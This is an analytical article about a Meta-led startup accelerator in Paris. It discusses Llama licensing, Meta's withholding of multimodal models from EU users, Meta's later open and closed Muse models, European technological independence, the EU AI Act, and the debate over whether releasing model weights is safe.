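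The terms were stricter during the first edition. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses banned training other models on Llama's output, so a startup that used Llama to write practice questions for a Mistral model would have broken the license. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1.

In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative concluded that the later licenses failed the same tests. In its FAQ, Meta responds to the question "Are Llama models open source?" without a yes or no. It calls the license a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse.

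### The models that European startups could not use

Meta released Llama 3.2 on September 25, 2024, just before the second edition began. Some of the new models could interpret images as well as text, and Meta withheld those from the EU. Its use policy gave no rights in them to anyone living in the EU or to any company with its principal place of business there. Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a blog post from the time of the release, that the models' pages on Hugging Face blocked downloads from the EU on Meta's instructions. Applicants to the second edition had to be based in the EU, so the exclusion probably applied to all five winners.

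Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the restriction to concerns about complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Open Source Initiative complained that Meta had not explained the restriction in the license.

According to Meta, the rule still allowed a company based outside the EU to build a product on these models, even with developers in its EU office, and sell it to European customers. An American company with an office in Paris could therefore use models that a French startup at Station F could not.

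The exclusion probably did little practical harm to the second edition. It did not cover text-only models, although the Open Source Initiative wrote as if it covered Llama as a whole. When a Hugging Face user asked about Llama 3.3 in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's Llama team replied that the model was text-only. Most of the winners worked with text, tables or voices, and could get image models from other developers. Pruna may have had the most to lose, since its customers decide which models it compresses.

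Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was a bigger problem. Its license text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, contains the same exclusion. This time all the released models accepted images, so European companies had no rights to any of them. When the third edition of the Meta-led program began in January 2026, its French startups could not legally build on the newest Llama.

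### What Meta releases now

Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, did not help the startups either, because Meta kept it closed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It was the first of the family that followed Llama and came out in April 2026, while the third edition was running. The startups could still use older Llama text models or models from other companies, which the program's rules had always allowed. But Meta was asking startups to build on open models while it had no current open language model of its own to offer them.

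This changed in August, about six weeks after the third edition was due to end, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters and its license as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't limit the number of users or exclude Europeans. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, welcomed the license but said the model was still not fully open source, since Meta had released the weights without the training data or code.

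Glimmer would have suited the program much better than Llama 4, and it is reasonably good for its size. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka found it slightly behind Qwen3.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on an independent index, but mostly ahead in Meta's own tests. He was more impressed by how little memory it needs, which would matter to a startup that has to rent processors.

In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model for coding and agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a license with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay. Three days earlier, Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights.

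Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. So for now, a startup can expect good open models from Meta but not its best ones.

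FAIR's researchers were supposed to mentor the startups in the first two editions. Its founder and first director, Yann LeCun, persuaded Meta to open the Paris laboratory in 2015. In November 2025 he confirmed that he was leaving to start a company headquartered in Paris, as Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*. By then Meta was concentrating on large language models under Wang, while LeCun doubted that such models could reach human-level intelligence.

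The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) described a "major reorganisation" of Meta's AI research division and about 8,000 job cuts across the company. The October model came from a newer unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. These changes may explain why HEC Paris did not mention FAIR when it advertised the third edition, but they do not prove that the laboratory has closed.

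### Did the program make Europe more dependent?

The Next Web criticized the program on June 25, 2024, the day after applications for the second edition opened. It argued that the EU was trying to rely less on foreign technology, and that an accelerator led by Meta "underscores this reliance". It said the program might also make moving to the United States more attractive to founders, or help a foreign company buy them out. As warnings, it cited DeepMind and Darktrace, two British AI companies sold to American buyers. PYMNTS, a business news site, also asked what the program meant for the long-term independence of Europe's technology sector.

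Nick Clegg's case for helping Europe catch up is a reasonable argument for supporting startups, but it is more about growth than independence. A French company can grow quickly using an American AI model and still need its developer for the next upgrade.

The Next Web accepted that Scaleway's role guaranteed that data would stay in the EU, and thought this would protect the program from the kind of trouble Meta had faced with the Irish data protection authority. About a week earlier, Meta had halted the European launch of its generative AI models at the authority's request.

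The comparison is a poor one, though, because the Irish authority was concerned about Meta's plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Running a finished model in a French data center protects the startup's customers, but it doesn't change what data Meta trained the model on. The third edition also went ahead without Scaleway, so even this protection depended on where each startup chose to rent its processors.

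The partners have a better reply, which is that a startup with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep its data to itself and does not have to worry that Meta will raise the price or switch the model off remotely. If the startup becomes unhappy with Llama, it can move to another model, though it will have to do some rebuilding.

This independence has limits. Under the Llama 3.2 license, Meta can end the agreement with a company that breaks the terms, and the company must then delete the model. California courts hear any dispute. More importantly, a company that has a copy of one model has no right to the next. A French company that had built on Llama 3.1 could keep using it but could not move to Llama 4.

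The startups' choices of models offer little support for the fear that the program would tie them to Meta. Jimini was already using Mistral's models during the program, and Pruna later built on a Chinese one. There is more evidence of dependence on American companies in general, since Jimini has added OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers and Neuralk sells through Amazon. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had no part in the program, so it is hard to blame the program for this.

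Of the ten companies, only Pollen, which was sold to the New York-based Hugging Face, clearly fits the warning about takeovers. Qevlar's possible move to New York is closer to The Next Web's other concern. But American investors and customers attract successful European startups even without the program, and two cases among ten are too few to show that it made such moves more likely.

*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) sets a higher standard for independence. It argues that Europe needs not only open licenses but also the technology, the teams, and a share in how projects are developed and governed. It recommends that the EU make the Open Source Initiative's AI definition a minimum requirement for funding, which Llama would not meet. By this standard, the program was useful but narrow. It helped European teams get better at adapting models, while Meta kept control of how Llama was developed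 and who could have it.

Meta has also changed how it argues for open models. In 2024, its executives told Europeans that these models would bring growth to Europe. In August 2026, Zuckerberg argued in a 6,500-word essay that American open models should be the best in the world, and in October Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. Constantin compared this with a speech in Turin a week earlier, in which the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba called open source Europe's only route to independence. Both companies want Europeans to build on their models. A startup that can switch between the two depends less on either, but Europe still has to develop its own models if it wants to do without both.

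### Meta's dispute with the EU over AI rules

Meta launched the program in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 of the Act exempts developers of models that are, in Constantin's words, "genuinely free and open" from some of the documentation that other developers must prepare for the EU's AI Office. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

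This gives Meta a reason to care about the word "open-source". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made this connection on his blog in April 2025. He then added a correction from the analyst Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta had been misusing the term since long before the AI Act, for example with React, its software for building websites. The Act may have strengthened this habit.

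Meta may also gain little from the exemption, because Llama's restrictions on users and uses make it hard to describe as free and open. Constantin suggests that the EU's rules reward Meta's current policy of opening weaker models and keeping the strongest closed. That seems right for Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache license, but less so for Muse Spark Open, whose license has commercial terms.

In 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was on the wrong path. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover.

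These duties fall mainly on companies that develop large models, so the dispute would have affected the startups mostly through Meta's decisions about what to release in Europe. The program was still politically useful to Meta as an example of openness helping European business.

The policy staff who publicly represented the second and third editions also took part in an AI event in Berlin in June 2024, where Meta advertised the program. According to heise online's *Meta invites to AI Day*, the speakers included Meta's public policy director for Europe and Naila Murray, the head of research at FAIR. The prominence of policy staff is not good evidence of why Meta created the program, because large companies often ask such people to speak about projects that other departments run.

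### Is it safe to release the weights?

On June 24, 2024, the day applications for the second edition opened, Station F hosted an "AI Open Source Day". The Prairie Institute's *AI Open Source Day* (2024) lists speakers from Meta, Hugging Face and Scaleway. LeCun and Thomas Wolf discussed why open science matters, and Meta and Hugging Face presented Llama 3 together.

A research director from Meta moderated one 45-minute panel, "How Openness Advances AI Safety". The Prairie Institute lists the panelists as Guillaume Avrin, the French government's national coordinator for AI; a co-founder of the AI testing company Giskard; and the head of responsible AI at IBM France. Given its title, the panel was more likely to discuss how openness helps safety than whether it does. Meta made a similar case in Berlin, where it repeatedly said that open source was good for the security of AI systems and held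 workshops on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

The main argument for this view is that more people can check an open model. Researchers who have the weights can look inside it, repeat a test under the same conditions, and try a fix. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions to the developer's servers and study the answers. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face went further at a 2023 workshop, contending that openness is the only way to provide meaningful transparency (Stanford CRFM, *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, 2023).

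Hugging Face's *Democratization of AI, Open Source, and AI Auditing* adds that few people have the skill or equipment to run a model themselves, and that much of the misuse happens through ordinary chat services. This argument was stronger when open models were harder to run. Muse Glimmer fits on a laptop, and Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, can run on two expensive desktop computers.

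The argument against release is that nobody can take the weights back. If someone discovers that a closed model gives dangerous help, the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. Meta's license requires users to delete Llama after a serious breach, but Meta cannot check private computers. The privacy that attracted Jimini to open models also keeps the developer from noticing misuse. Another participant in the Stanford workshop said it was "not costless" to release highly capable systems to the public.

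Developers can try to reduce the danger by banning harmful uses in the license, as Meta did with Llama. Hugging Face has defended "Responsible AI Licenses" that do the same. A license with such bans is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow restrictions on fields of use. The bans probably do little to stop criminals and are more likely to influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, including most of the startups in the program.

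Meta now accepts part of the case against releasing model weights. Wang gave two reasons for keeping the most powerful models closed, safety and "capabilities". The second suggests that Meta may also want to protect a commercial advantage. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and reported that the model met the company's thresholds for release. This is better than releasing the model untested, but users may be able to remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

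On this view, the danger depends mostly on how capable the model is, and the models available to the first two cohorts were much weaker than those of late 2026. The startups were also adapting weights that anyone could already download, so the program added almost nothing to the risk of the release itself, though it had more influence over what the startups did next. The mentors were well placed to teach the teams to check that fine-tuning had not weakened a model's safeguards, but the partners did not advertise this training.
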